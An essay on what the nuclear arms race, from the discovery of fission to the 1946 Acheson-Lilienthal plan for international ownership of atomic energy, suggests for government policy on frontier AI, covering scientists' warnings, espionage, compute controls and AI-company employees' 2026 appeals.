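# Lessons from the nuclear arms race for government policy on advanced AI

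## The atomic bomb, advanced AI and the argument that links them

The nuclear analogy in artificial intelligence (AI) policy means drawing lessons for governing advanced AI from how states handled nuclear weapons after 1945. Advanced AI, often called frontier AI, refers to the most capable general AI systems at a given time and their expected successors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists the resemblances that writers usually cite to justify the comparison: both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, both can do great good or great harm, and states see both as sources of strategic advantage.

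The comparison spread in public debate after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by the historian Röhrlich, recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, was a precedent for regulating AI. Later that month Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined more than 350 researchers and executives in signing a one-sentence statement that, as Goudarzi (2023) reported, listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The film director Christopher Nolan, whose *Oppenheimer* opened that July, spoke of AI scientists having an "Oppenheimer moment". According to Gardels, in *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI*, Nolan meant that they feared the destructive potential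 of what they had made.

### Fissile material

A nuclear weapon draws its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and one or more new neutrons, which can split other nuclei. With enough material in the right arrangement, this becomes a self-sustaining chain reaction. In weapons policy, "fissile material" means the plutonium or enriched uranium required to make any nuclear weapon.

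Uranium-235 and plutonium are both hard to obtain. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which has three more neutrons and almost identical chemical and physical properties. Raising the share of uranium-235, called enrichment, is therefore difficult and requires expensive plants. Power reactors ordinarily run on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is typically at 90 percent or more. The same commercial plants can produce either if their operators reconfigure them. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a state has to make it by irradiating uranium in a reactor and extracting the plutonium from the spent fuel. The extraction uses well-established chemistry, but the fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it by remote control behind heavy shielding.

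Lack of fissile material is the main constraint on building a bomb, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). Producing it took most of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts total spending to the end of 1945 at about $1.89 billion in the money of the time. About 84 percent went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. About 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the weapons. Haste explains part of the imbalance, since Oak Ridge ran three enrichment methods side by side. Cost share is also a poor measure of scientific difficulty.

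This physical bottleneck later gave governments something to count and guard. The IAEA uses a system of accounting and inspection, known as safeguards, to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. However, the Union of Concerned Scientists cautions that the agency has only a limited ability to confirm a country's declared stock independently.

### From fission to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

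The dates below come mainly from the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The History of Nuclear Proliferation*, the Atomic Archive and the Federation of American Scientists.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Germany, obtain results that Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch interpret as the fission of uranium |
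| August 1939 | Albert Einstein writes to President Franklin Roosevelt that research on chain reactions might lead to powerful bombs |
| 1942 | Roosevelt approves production of a bomb in January; the Army sets up the Manhattan Project in August; Enrico Fermi's team achieves a self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in December |
| July–August 1945 | The United States tests a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July, then bombs Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August |
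| June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents an American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations; the Soviet Union opposes it |
| January 1947 | The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, takes over the US programme |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| January 1950 | President Harry Truman orders faster work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that also uses the fusion of light nuclei |
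| October 1952 | The United States explodes the first thermonuclear (hydrogen) device, with a yield of 10.4 megatons |
| December 1953 | President Dwight Eisenhower proposes an international atomic agency in the "Atoms for Peace" speech |
| November 1955 | The Soviet Union tests its first true hydrogen bomb |
| July 1957 | The IAEA comes into being |
| October 1962 | The discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brings the superpowers close to nuclear war |
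| August 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conclude the Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| October 1964 | China tests its first nuclear weapon |
| July 1968 | The two superpowers, Britain and 58 other states sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states forswear nuclear weapons in return for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament talks |
| March 1970 | The NPT enters into force |

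### Oppenheimer's offices

J. Robert Oppenheimer (1904–1967) was an American theoretical physicist who taught at Berkeley and the California Institute of Technology. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, asked him to lead the laboratory that would design the bomb. The choice was surprising because, according to the Department of Energy's biography, Oppenheimer had almost no administrative experience and his left-wing associations from the 1930s troubled the project's security staff. He directed the laboratory, at Los Alamos, from 1943 until he resigned in October 1945.

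Oppenheimer's government posts after that were advisory. In early 1946 he was the physicist on a five-member board of consultants whose recommendations became the first American plan for international control, the 1940s term for placing dangerous atomic activities under an international body. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* credits him with the plan's central idea. From 1947 to 1952 he chaired the General Advisory Committee, the panel of scientists and engineers that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, while running the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research centre in Princeton. In 1952 he joined a State Department panel on disarmament. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* list Vannevar Bush, who had overseen wartime science, and Allen Dulles of the CIA among the other members.

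This influence ended on 29 June 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. The clearance would have expired 32 hours later, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The hearing had centred on his old associations and his resistance to the hydrogen bomb. He had never held the power to decide nuclear policy, which lay with presidents, their cabinets and the commissioners, so the public argument about him concerns his advice and whether anyone took it.

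### What advanced AI is made from

An advanced AI system is a very large neural network, a chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called model weights. Developers start with nearly random weights and feed the network text, images and other data. The network makes a prediction, such as the next word in a passage. A training algorithm then measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a huge number of repetitions the network predicts well, and developers then train it on tasks such as answering questions or writing software.

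An AI model is made from data, algorithms and compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who copies that file has the model, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. People looking for a counterpart to fissile material have focused most on compute. Hatz cites Girish Sastry and colleagues (2024), who argue that chips give governments a means of control that data and algorithms do not, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain.

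Private companies build these systems. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the leaders, and several Chinese firms compete with them. Röhrlich notes that in the 1950s, by contrast, states controlled most risky nuclear technology. Some AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. One route they discuss is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

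### Markey's argument

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts gave the case for learning from Oppenheimer its clearest short form in July 2023, in the week after Nolan's film opened. Markey then chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for nuclear safety. The argument in Markey (2023), in *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI’s Danger*, has four premises, the last of which is also its practical conclusion:

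1. The United States rejected Oppenheimer's advice on nuclear weapons.
2. The nuclear arms race followed from that rejection.
3. AI now stands at a point similar to that of nuclear technology in the 1940s.
4. Governments should therefore regulate AI and cooperate over it early.

In the first premise, Markey treats two pieces of Oppenheimer's advice as one. Oppenheimer advised Washington to work even with its worst enemies to put the dangerous side of nuclear technology under international control while still pursuing the peaceful side. He also warned against an arms race in ever more powerful weapons. He gave the two pieces of advice at different times and to different officials, and a reader could accept that the government ignored one without accepting that it ignored both.

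The second premise concerns what caused the arms race. Markey says the country turned on "the man and the idea" and started the race by developing hydrogen bombs and new delivery systems and by testing in the open air. The harms Markey lists are cancers among New Mexicans, Marshall Islanders and members of the Navajo Nation, wasted money, close calls, and the spread of nuclear weapons to other states. A 2024 Time article, which covers nuclear weapons but not AI, describes a mechanism that Markey only implies. Oppenheimer and like-minded officials expected other industrial nations to work out the bomb's "secrets" soon. They thought an American monopoly would make the Soviet Union feel insecure and lead it to build its own bomb to restore the balance. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, believed the United States could and should keep its monopoly. According to the article, Truman leaned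 towards Byrnes, the terms offered to Moscow in 1946 looked one-sided, and the resulting race produced almost 70,000 warheads at its peak.

Markey bases the third premise on timing and danger. The AI revolution is in its early stages, companies are racing to release products, and, as in the 1940s, there is a "critical window" to shape the technology. The dangers Markey lists vary considerably in scale, and include harm to teenagers' mental health, biased decisions in policing and lending, the energy use of large models, and weapons. Researchers had asked a generative model to design chemical weapons, and it produced 40,000 candidates in six hours. Markey's sharpest worry about governments is that they might automate the launch of nuclear weapons and remove humans from the decision.

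The remedies in the fourth premise are mostly domestic. Markey asked Congress to pass three of his own bills, which covered children's online privacy, algorithmic transparency and barring AI from launching nuclear weapons, and then to regulate the industry more broadly. On international cooperation, he said only that the United States must be open to working with allies and adversaries against civilian and military abuses of AI. He proposed no institution or treaty.

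Others draw a rival lesson from the same history. They argue that the Manhattan Project shows a determined government can build a decisive technology within a few years, and that a government facing a dangerous competitor should build it first. In 2024, a US government commission called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

### How researchers use the comparison

Scholars have drawn on nuclear history for a wider range of purposes than either camp. Sophia Hatz, of Uppsala University in Sweden, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that paired AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation". Hatz kept those that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly used the nuclear domain to gain insight into it, then searched their reference lists for more. The final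 set of 43 excludes works that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued only for extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI, such as AI-enabled weapons.

Hatz sorts them into four problem areas. One is the early development of a transformative technology, for which researchers study the years from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control.

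In international security, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe (2022) modelled a technology race by combining the dilemma of a nuclear arms race, in which each side weighs power against the risk of catastrophe, with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of a patent race. They found that investing in safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

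The third area is work on international institutions and agreements. The IAEA is both the favourite model and the most criticised, and the recurring difficulty is verification, or how parties check that the others keep an agreement. The fourth area, domestic safety regulation, is relatively new. Researchers in this area study nuclear liability law, accident reporting and bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hatz finds them fairly optimistic that AI regulators can adapt what already works.

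The usual objection to all this is that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for policies to carry over from one to the other. Hatz replies that supplying a template is only one use of the analogy, and identifies three more that need much less resemblance:

- **Vocabulary.** Nuclear strategy has well-developed theories of deterrence and stability, and analysts can use them to say precisely how competition over AI works, including where it differs from the Cold War.
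- **Warning.** Failed policies show what to avoid, and finding that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a useful result.
- **Wider options.** In the 1940s serious people proposed that nations hand over the most dangerous technology of the day to an international body, and that precedent makes it easier to discuss equally ambitious plans for AI.

Markey uses the history of nuclear weapons as a warning, while those who want a Manhattan Project for AI use it as a model to follow, so their argument depends more on AI being similar to nuclear weapons.

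Hatz included only works that engaged with nuclear history and derived recommendations from it, so the 43 works largely leave out people who think the comparison worthless and say so briefly. The review documents how researchers use the analogy, but not whether governments that reason from it make better policy. Evidence on that question is inherently limited. Among the works reviewed, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) observe that the early nuclear age is a single case, and Toby Ord (2022) observes that we cannot know from history what would have happened if people had chosen differently. Markey's second premise is a claim about what would have happened, since it implies that a government that had listened to Oppenheimer could have avoided the arms race.

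## Scientists' warnings before the bomb was used, 1939 to 1945

Markey's account starts with advice Oppenheimer gave after the war. Other physicists had tried to influence nuclear policy before anyone used a bomb, and Leo Szilard had tried before any government had a programme to build one.

### Szilard's campaign against publication

Szilard was a Hungarian physicist who moved to England in 1933 to escape the Nazi persecution of Jews. He soon saw that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous power. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he tried to control the idea from the start, taking out a patent and persuading the British government to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain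 reaction was unworkable, as it was with the mechanisms he then had in mind, and they suspected that he wanted the patent for money.

The discovery of fission in December 1938 gave Szilard a real mechanism for a chain reaction. By then he was in New York, and he took his worries to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University. Fermi doubted that a splitting uranium nucleus would release enough neutrons to keep a reaction going, and he answered the request for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard later said that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) finds the same confusion over the word in AI, where developers call it conservative to assume that progress will not beat expectations and safety researchers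 to assume that it will.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the head of a leading group in Paris, that physicists in New York might want to withhold results and that he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. When no cable came, the Paris team assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March it published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

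The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They were finishing their papers on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian émigré, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication basic to scientific morality, but accepted the majority view and asked the journal to wait. When news of the French article reached New York, he felt there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission released, was still unpublished.

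At the end of March Szilard's circle cabled a more practical scheme to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, supported the plan, and a group in Washington working on similar experiments promised to join. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but went along with the plan.

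Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and needed to publish first to win funding to develop it. His team also doubted that everyone would honour a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have carried more weight. A press release also wrongly reported that the Washington group had announced the French result first, which made it look as if the main facts were leaking out anyway.

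On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both governments then started official research programmes. Soviet physicists may have reacted the same way.

Szilard had more success in keeping fission research secret after the war began. The government's uranium committee, set up in response to his and Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, left secrecy to the physicists. Szilard withheld his own reactor calculations and asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so was suitable for reactors. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually took Szilard's side. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton agreed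 to hold back a paper that, though he did not realise it, described the easiest route to a bomb, through plutonium. The following month Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin got journal editors to submit fission papers to a committee of physicists, which within weeks controlled all American publication on the subject. The fall of France had changed physicists' minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

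It is hard to say how much this achieved. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because German scientists had measured carbon wrongly, given up on it and come to depend on scarce heavy water. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently did not notice. Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk research group, because people had cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a disruptive technology and reduced its danger. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Szilard's patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. Judging by the odds at the time, the campaign against publication probably slowed the German project, but that project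 fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

### Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

Bohr went to heads of government instead of other scientists. He had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned in England how far the Manhattan Project had got. Oppenheimer later explained Bohr's reasoning in lectures that The New York Review of Books published in shortened form. Bohr was certain that, as things stood, the alliance with the Soviet Union would not survive the peace, and he expected an arms race. He wanted Roosevelt, or someone with Roosevelt's authority, to approach Stalin before the bomb existed. The West would offer cooperation in science and industry, and each side would let the others see anything that might threaten the world's security. Bohr knew such openness would be out of character for the Soviet government but hoped an early, friendly offer might change its policy.

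Timing was essential to the proposal. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) includes parts of Bohr's wartime memoranda. In July 1944 he warned that without an agreement on control, a "perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. In March 1945 he added that control would have to cover every major technical enterprise, industrial as well as military. In the same memorandum, as Oppenheimer quoted it, Bohr argued against waiting because an approach made after preparations for a race were well advanced might look like coercion, which no great nation would give in to.

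Bohr met Churchill in May 1944, but Churchill and his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, bickered, and Bohr could hardly talk. His meeting with Roosevelt in August, which Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter had arranged, went much better, and Bohr left greatly encouraged.

Within weeks Roosevelt and Churchill turned Bohr down. They met in September at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled a short memorandum, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project). They rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" with a view to international control. They agreed to keep the matter in the utmost secrecy and noted that, "after mature consideration", they might use a finished bomb against the Japanese. They also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure he leaked nothing, "particularly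 to the Russians".

Bohr wanted a private approach to Stalin, not an announcement to the world, with a public explanation only if the two sides reached some understanding. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records a meeting with Roosevelt a few days after Hyde Park that helps to explain the confusion. Roosevelt was worried about security, and asked how far officials had taken Bohr into the project and how Frankfurter had learned of it. Vannevar Bush vouched for Bohr's discretion, but believed that Bohr's ideas involved immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany and joint British and American control after the war. The last of these was close to the opposite of Bohr's plan. Bush himself feared that too close a partnership with Britain would spoil relations with Russia, but felt unable to say so because Cherwell was in the room. Because of secrecy, Bush had a mistaken idea of what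 Bohr wanted, even though he shared Bohr's main concern. Roosevelt had also discussed post-war policy with Churchill without first consulting his own advisers.

The outcome depended on Roosevelt and Churchill, and Roosevelt's death in April 1945 left the responsible American officials without an authenticated text of the agreement. Henry Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy, according to the editors' notes to Churchill's covering letter, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Szilard was trying to reach Roosevelt that spring and, according to the *CERN Courier*, had Einstein write another letter asking the president to see Szilard.

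Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill blocked the plan. That seems generous to Roosevelt, given the memorandum he initialled and his questions to Bush. Ord argues that in retrospect the plan had little downside, because Soviet spies already had access to the technology. But he is unsure whether approaching Stalin would have done much to avoid the Cold War, or whether it was a good idea given what was known in 1944.

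### The Franck Report and Oppenheimer's panel

In June 1945, a month before the first test, scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory put their own case to Stimson. The physicist James Franck chaired their committee of seven, which included Szilard. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began from the claim that the American monopoly could not last, because scientists elsewhere understood the basic physics and the Soviet Union probably had uranium of its own. The committee thought that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later.

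The *Franck Report* argued that having more and better bombs would not make the United States safe either, because the advantage of a surprise attack might tempt a weaker rival to strike first. The remaining protection was an international agreement, but the committee feared that if the United States used the bomb without warning, other countries would not trust it to abolish a weapon it had built in secret. The report therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. To enforce an agreement, it suggested rationing uranium ore or, if states trusted each other more, tracking every pound mined.

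For readers who thought agreement impossible, the committee argued that if a race was inevitable, the United States should delay its start by keeping the bomb hidden, because other nations would join only reluctantly while they were unsure whether such a weapon worked. This argument is hard to reconcile with the proposal for a demonstration. The committee also acknowledged that other governments might already know about the project, in which case concealment would only add to their mistrust.

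The report had difficulty reaching anyone who could act on it. Franck took it to Washington, where, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago project, attached a note objecting that the committee had left out the lives the bomb would probably save. He also argued that the world would have no adequate warning about a future war if nobody used the bomb in this one. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016), Stimson responded to the report by asking his scientific panel for an opinion. The museum considers it uncertain whether he ever saw the report.

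The panel consisted of Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer. It advised the Interim Committee, a mostly civilian group under Stimson that was to recommend how to use the bomb and what to do about atomic energy after the war. The committee had already recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. On 16 June the panel replied in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, signed by Oppenheimer, that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems of atomic power. Five days later the Interim Committee sided with the panel and chose a war plant surrounded by other buildings as its preferred target, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

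Oppenheimer's advice on using the bomb matched what the government did, so the picture of him as an ignored prophet is incomplete. According to the museum, officials had created the panel partly to appease scientists who were unhappy about military use. Oppenheimer's position therefore helped officials counter the scientists' protest, even though he largely shared their fears about the future.

The panel also recommended that Washington talk to its allies, including the Soviet Union, before using the bomb, but the government paid much less attention to this advice. The Interim Committee settled for having Truman mention a new weapon at the Potsdam conference in July. By Oppenheimer's account, Truman dismissed his interpreter to keep things casual and told Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon, and Stalin wished him luck. Oppenheimer called this "carrying casualness rather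 far". Markey's claim that Washington rejected Oppenheimer's advice is therefore true of consulting Moscow in 1945, but not of the decision to bomb Japan.

In a last attempt on 17 July, Szilard and 69 other Manhattan Project scientists petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first had a chance to surrender on known terms. They also asked him to consider the danger of an arms race. The petition never reached him. According to Ord, its main result was that General Groves took action against Szilard and fired many of the signers.

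Ord traces the scientists' exclusion from the policy debate to Roosevelt, who left nuclear policy to a small political committee after seeing the British bomb study of 1941. Bush then told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord considers this a large mistake, because the politicians spent very little time thinking about the bomb and the scientists did much of the most insightful work. The government could have commissioned their advice without promising to follow it. By the time the Chicago scientists gave advice uninvited, scientists had been excluded for years and the project had cost almost $2 billion. Szilard recalled James Byrnes saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money.

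### Soviet espionage and the length of a lead

Soviet intelligence got into the American project despite the secrecy that kept American scientists from debating the bomb. John Cairncross, a British official, sent Moscow a summary of the British study in September 1941, at about the time American scientists first saw the study. By March 1943 Soviet agents had reported that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944, later passed on a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Ord cites a Soviet estimate that the spies' material came to 10,000 typed pages, and writes that historians often credit the spies with speeding up the Soviet programme by one to two years.

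Soviet scientists also learned from American efforts at secrecy. They realised that the United States must be working on a bomb when prominent physicists' names disappeared from the journals. After the war they compared two editions of the official American account sentence by sentence. They noticed that the censors had cut a line about a problem that can stall reactors, and concluded that the problem was important.

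Ord applies this to the idea that developers could first build more powerful AI and then work out how to control it just before it reaches general intelligence. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, Ord argues, key ideas would leak within about two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind and the leader would have almost no time for safety work, so it has to be done alongside the work of making AI more powerful. One objection is that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and it could recruit from a large network of communist sympathisers. Ord thinks this objection has some merit, but guesses that espionage will keep working well for those who choose to use it.

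Ord's estimate concerns ideas, but the Soviet Union needed more than ideas to build a bomb. It had the details of the plutonium bomb by October 1945 but still needed uranium, reactors and almost four years to build one. A rival that stole only the methods for training an AI model would also need the compute to use them. Stolen model weights would be worse for the leader, because the thief could skip the training. A leading AI company may therefore have more time than Ord suggests if it loses only its ideas, and less if it loses its weights.

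Hatz reports a different concern from Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who argue that secrecy can severely damage deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation requires. Bush's mistaken account of Bohr's plan illustrates the damage to deliberation.

### AI company employees in 2026

In an open letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Manhattan Project scientists could not have published such a letter, because the project's existence was secret. The letter also differs from Szilard's scheme of 1939, which relied on each laboratory to restrain itself. AI companies have the same reasons to refuse such a scheme that Joliot had. A company that holds back alone may lose money and its place in the field, so it is reasonable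 to ask governments to act.

A dispute at OpenAI later in the year showed the limits on what such employees can do. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open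 disagreement on safety.

In both accounts, the company decides what its staff may tell outsiders. The Chicago scientists were in a similar position, although the OpenAI researchers could take their case to the press as soon as they lost their jobs.

AI experts probably have more influence over public debate than the physicists had before Hiroshima, but less over any single decision. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that many more people have access to AI technology than had access to nuclear secrets. Experts can therefore talk to voters and legislators about systems that those people use. The bomb was a single government project, and the physicists had better access to the people in charge of it. Bohr spoke to both Roosevelt and Churchill, and Oppenheimer's panel advised the committee that recommended using the bomb. An AI researcher who persuades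 one company to slow down may have no effect on the others.

An opinion article in Common Dreams draws a more hopeful lesson from the Manhattan Project: that scientists have "considerable influence and agency" and a matching moral responsibility. The record before Hiroshima gives limited support to this view. Ord describes elite scientists as a scarce resource that no country could easily have increased during the war, but this scarcity did not give the scientists who objected in 1945 a say in how the government used the bomb.

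Critics can also discount what AI experts recommend because the experts work for AI companies. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation for the leading AI developers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). British physicists had suspected Szilard of similar self-interest over a patent that never made much difference. Common Dreams puts the combined stake of Anthropic's founders and employees at $433 billion after the company's first day on the stock market. Employees with shares who ask for slower development appear to be arguing against their own financial interest, unless the rules they want would also hold back their competitors.

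## Oppenheimer's 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy

In January 1946, six months after the Chicago scientists' petition failed to reach Truman, the government asked Oppenheimer for the kind of advice it had discouraged during the war. James Byrnes, by then secretary of state, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how to control atomic energy. Vannevar Bush and General Groves were members. The committee appointed a board of consultants that included Oppenheimer. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. The other three consultants were executives at New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric.

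The consultants toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and worked almost full time for more than seven weeks. At first they expected only to list options and the weaknesses of each, but they unanimously agreed on a single plan, set out in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). The State Department published the report at the end of March as a basis for discussion, not as policy. It became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, but Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, identifies Oppenheimer as the primary author.

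### Why the board rejected inspection

Most people who wanted to "outlaw" the bomb had in mind a scheme in which nations would promise not to make one and international inspectors would check that they complied. The consultants started from this scheme but gave it up.

Inspection would have been difficult partly for technical reasons. The same reactors and enrichment plants can serve peaceful or military ends, so inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with a legal plant. They would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon and know each plant as well as its operators did. They would also have to keep up with research, because they could not look for a factory that used a principle they did not know about. The consultants thought an agency that only inspected would soon fall behind the people it was checking.

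Staffing such an agency would be difficult too. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding a single gaseous diffusion plant (one of the types that enriched uranium at Oak Ridge) would take 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question people of every rank and track where scientists, probably including students, worked. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that able scientists would want the job, and compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined Prohibition squads.

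The consultants gave most weight to national rivalry. If every country ran its own plants, each would worry that another was secretly preparing to make bombs, and would have a strong reason to do the same. The consultants saw "no prospect of security" in agreements that relied on inspection alone. They concluded that an international Atomic Development Authority should carry out the dangerous activities, and that nations and their citizens should have no legal right to do so.

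The board wanted to keep inspection but reduce the task to one inspectors could manage. International ownership would do this by changing what counted as a violation. If nations may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine still has to find out where the ore goes. Under the board's plan, only the Authority could mine uranium, so any other mine would be a violation regardless of its owner's intent. Ownership also addressed the problem of expertise, since the Authority would build reactors and run its own laboratories, and its engineers could learn what was happening in a country's industry while helping to run it.

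The IAEA later adopted inspections of nationally owned plants, the method the board had rejected. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) makes a fairly optimistic case that a similar approach, based on chips, could work for the largest AI training runs.

### Dangerous and safe activities

The board classed an activity as dangerous if its installation, as built or after subtle alterations, solved one of the main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough fissile material of the right quality, or turning it into a weapon. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though it is only an early step in making a bomb.

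| Dangerous: for the Authority alone | Safe: open to nations and companies, under licence where necessary |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Use of radioactive tracers in medicine and science |
| Enriching uranium | Small research reactors |
| Running reactors that make plutonium and plants that extract it | Power reactors that use treated fuel and contain no extra uranium or thorium |
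| Research on atomic explosives | Other research |

The Authority would own or lease the mines and own the refineries, the enrichment plants and the large reactors. It would keep ownership of the fissile material and lease it to licensed users. Safe power reactors would burn fuel that could only be made in dangerous reactors, which the Authority would run. The board estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one from a dangerous reactor, so the Authority would generate about half of the world's atomic power. It would also do research on atomic explosives, because otherwise it might not recognise a new kind of weapons work.

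The plan depended on uranium, the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Summerscales quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who traces the plan to Oppenheimer's belief that control had to rest on something other than secrecy. Nobody could build a bomb without uranium, however much they knew, so an authority that held the uranium could eventually stop keeping the knowledge secret.

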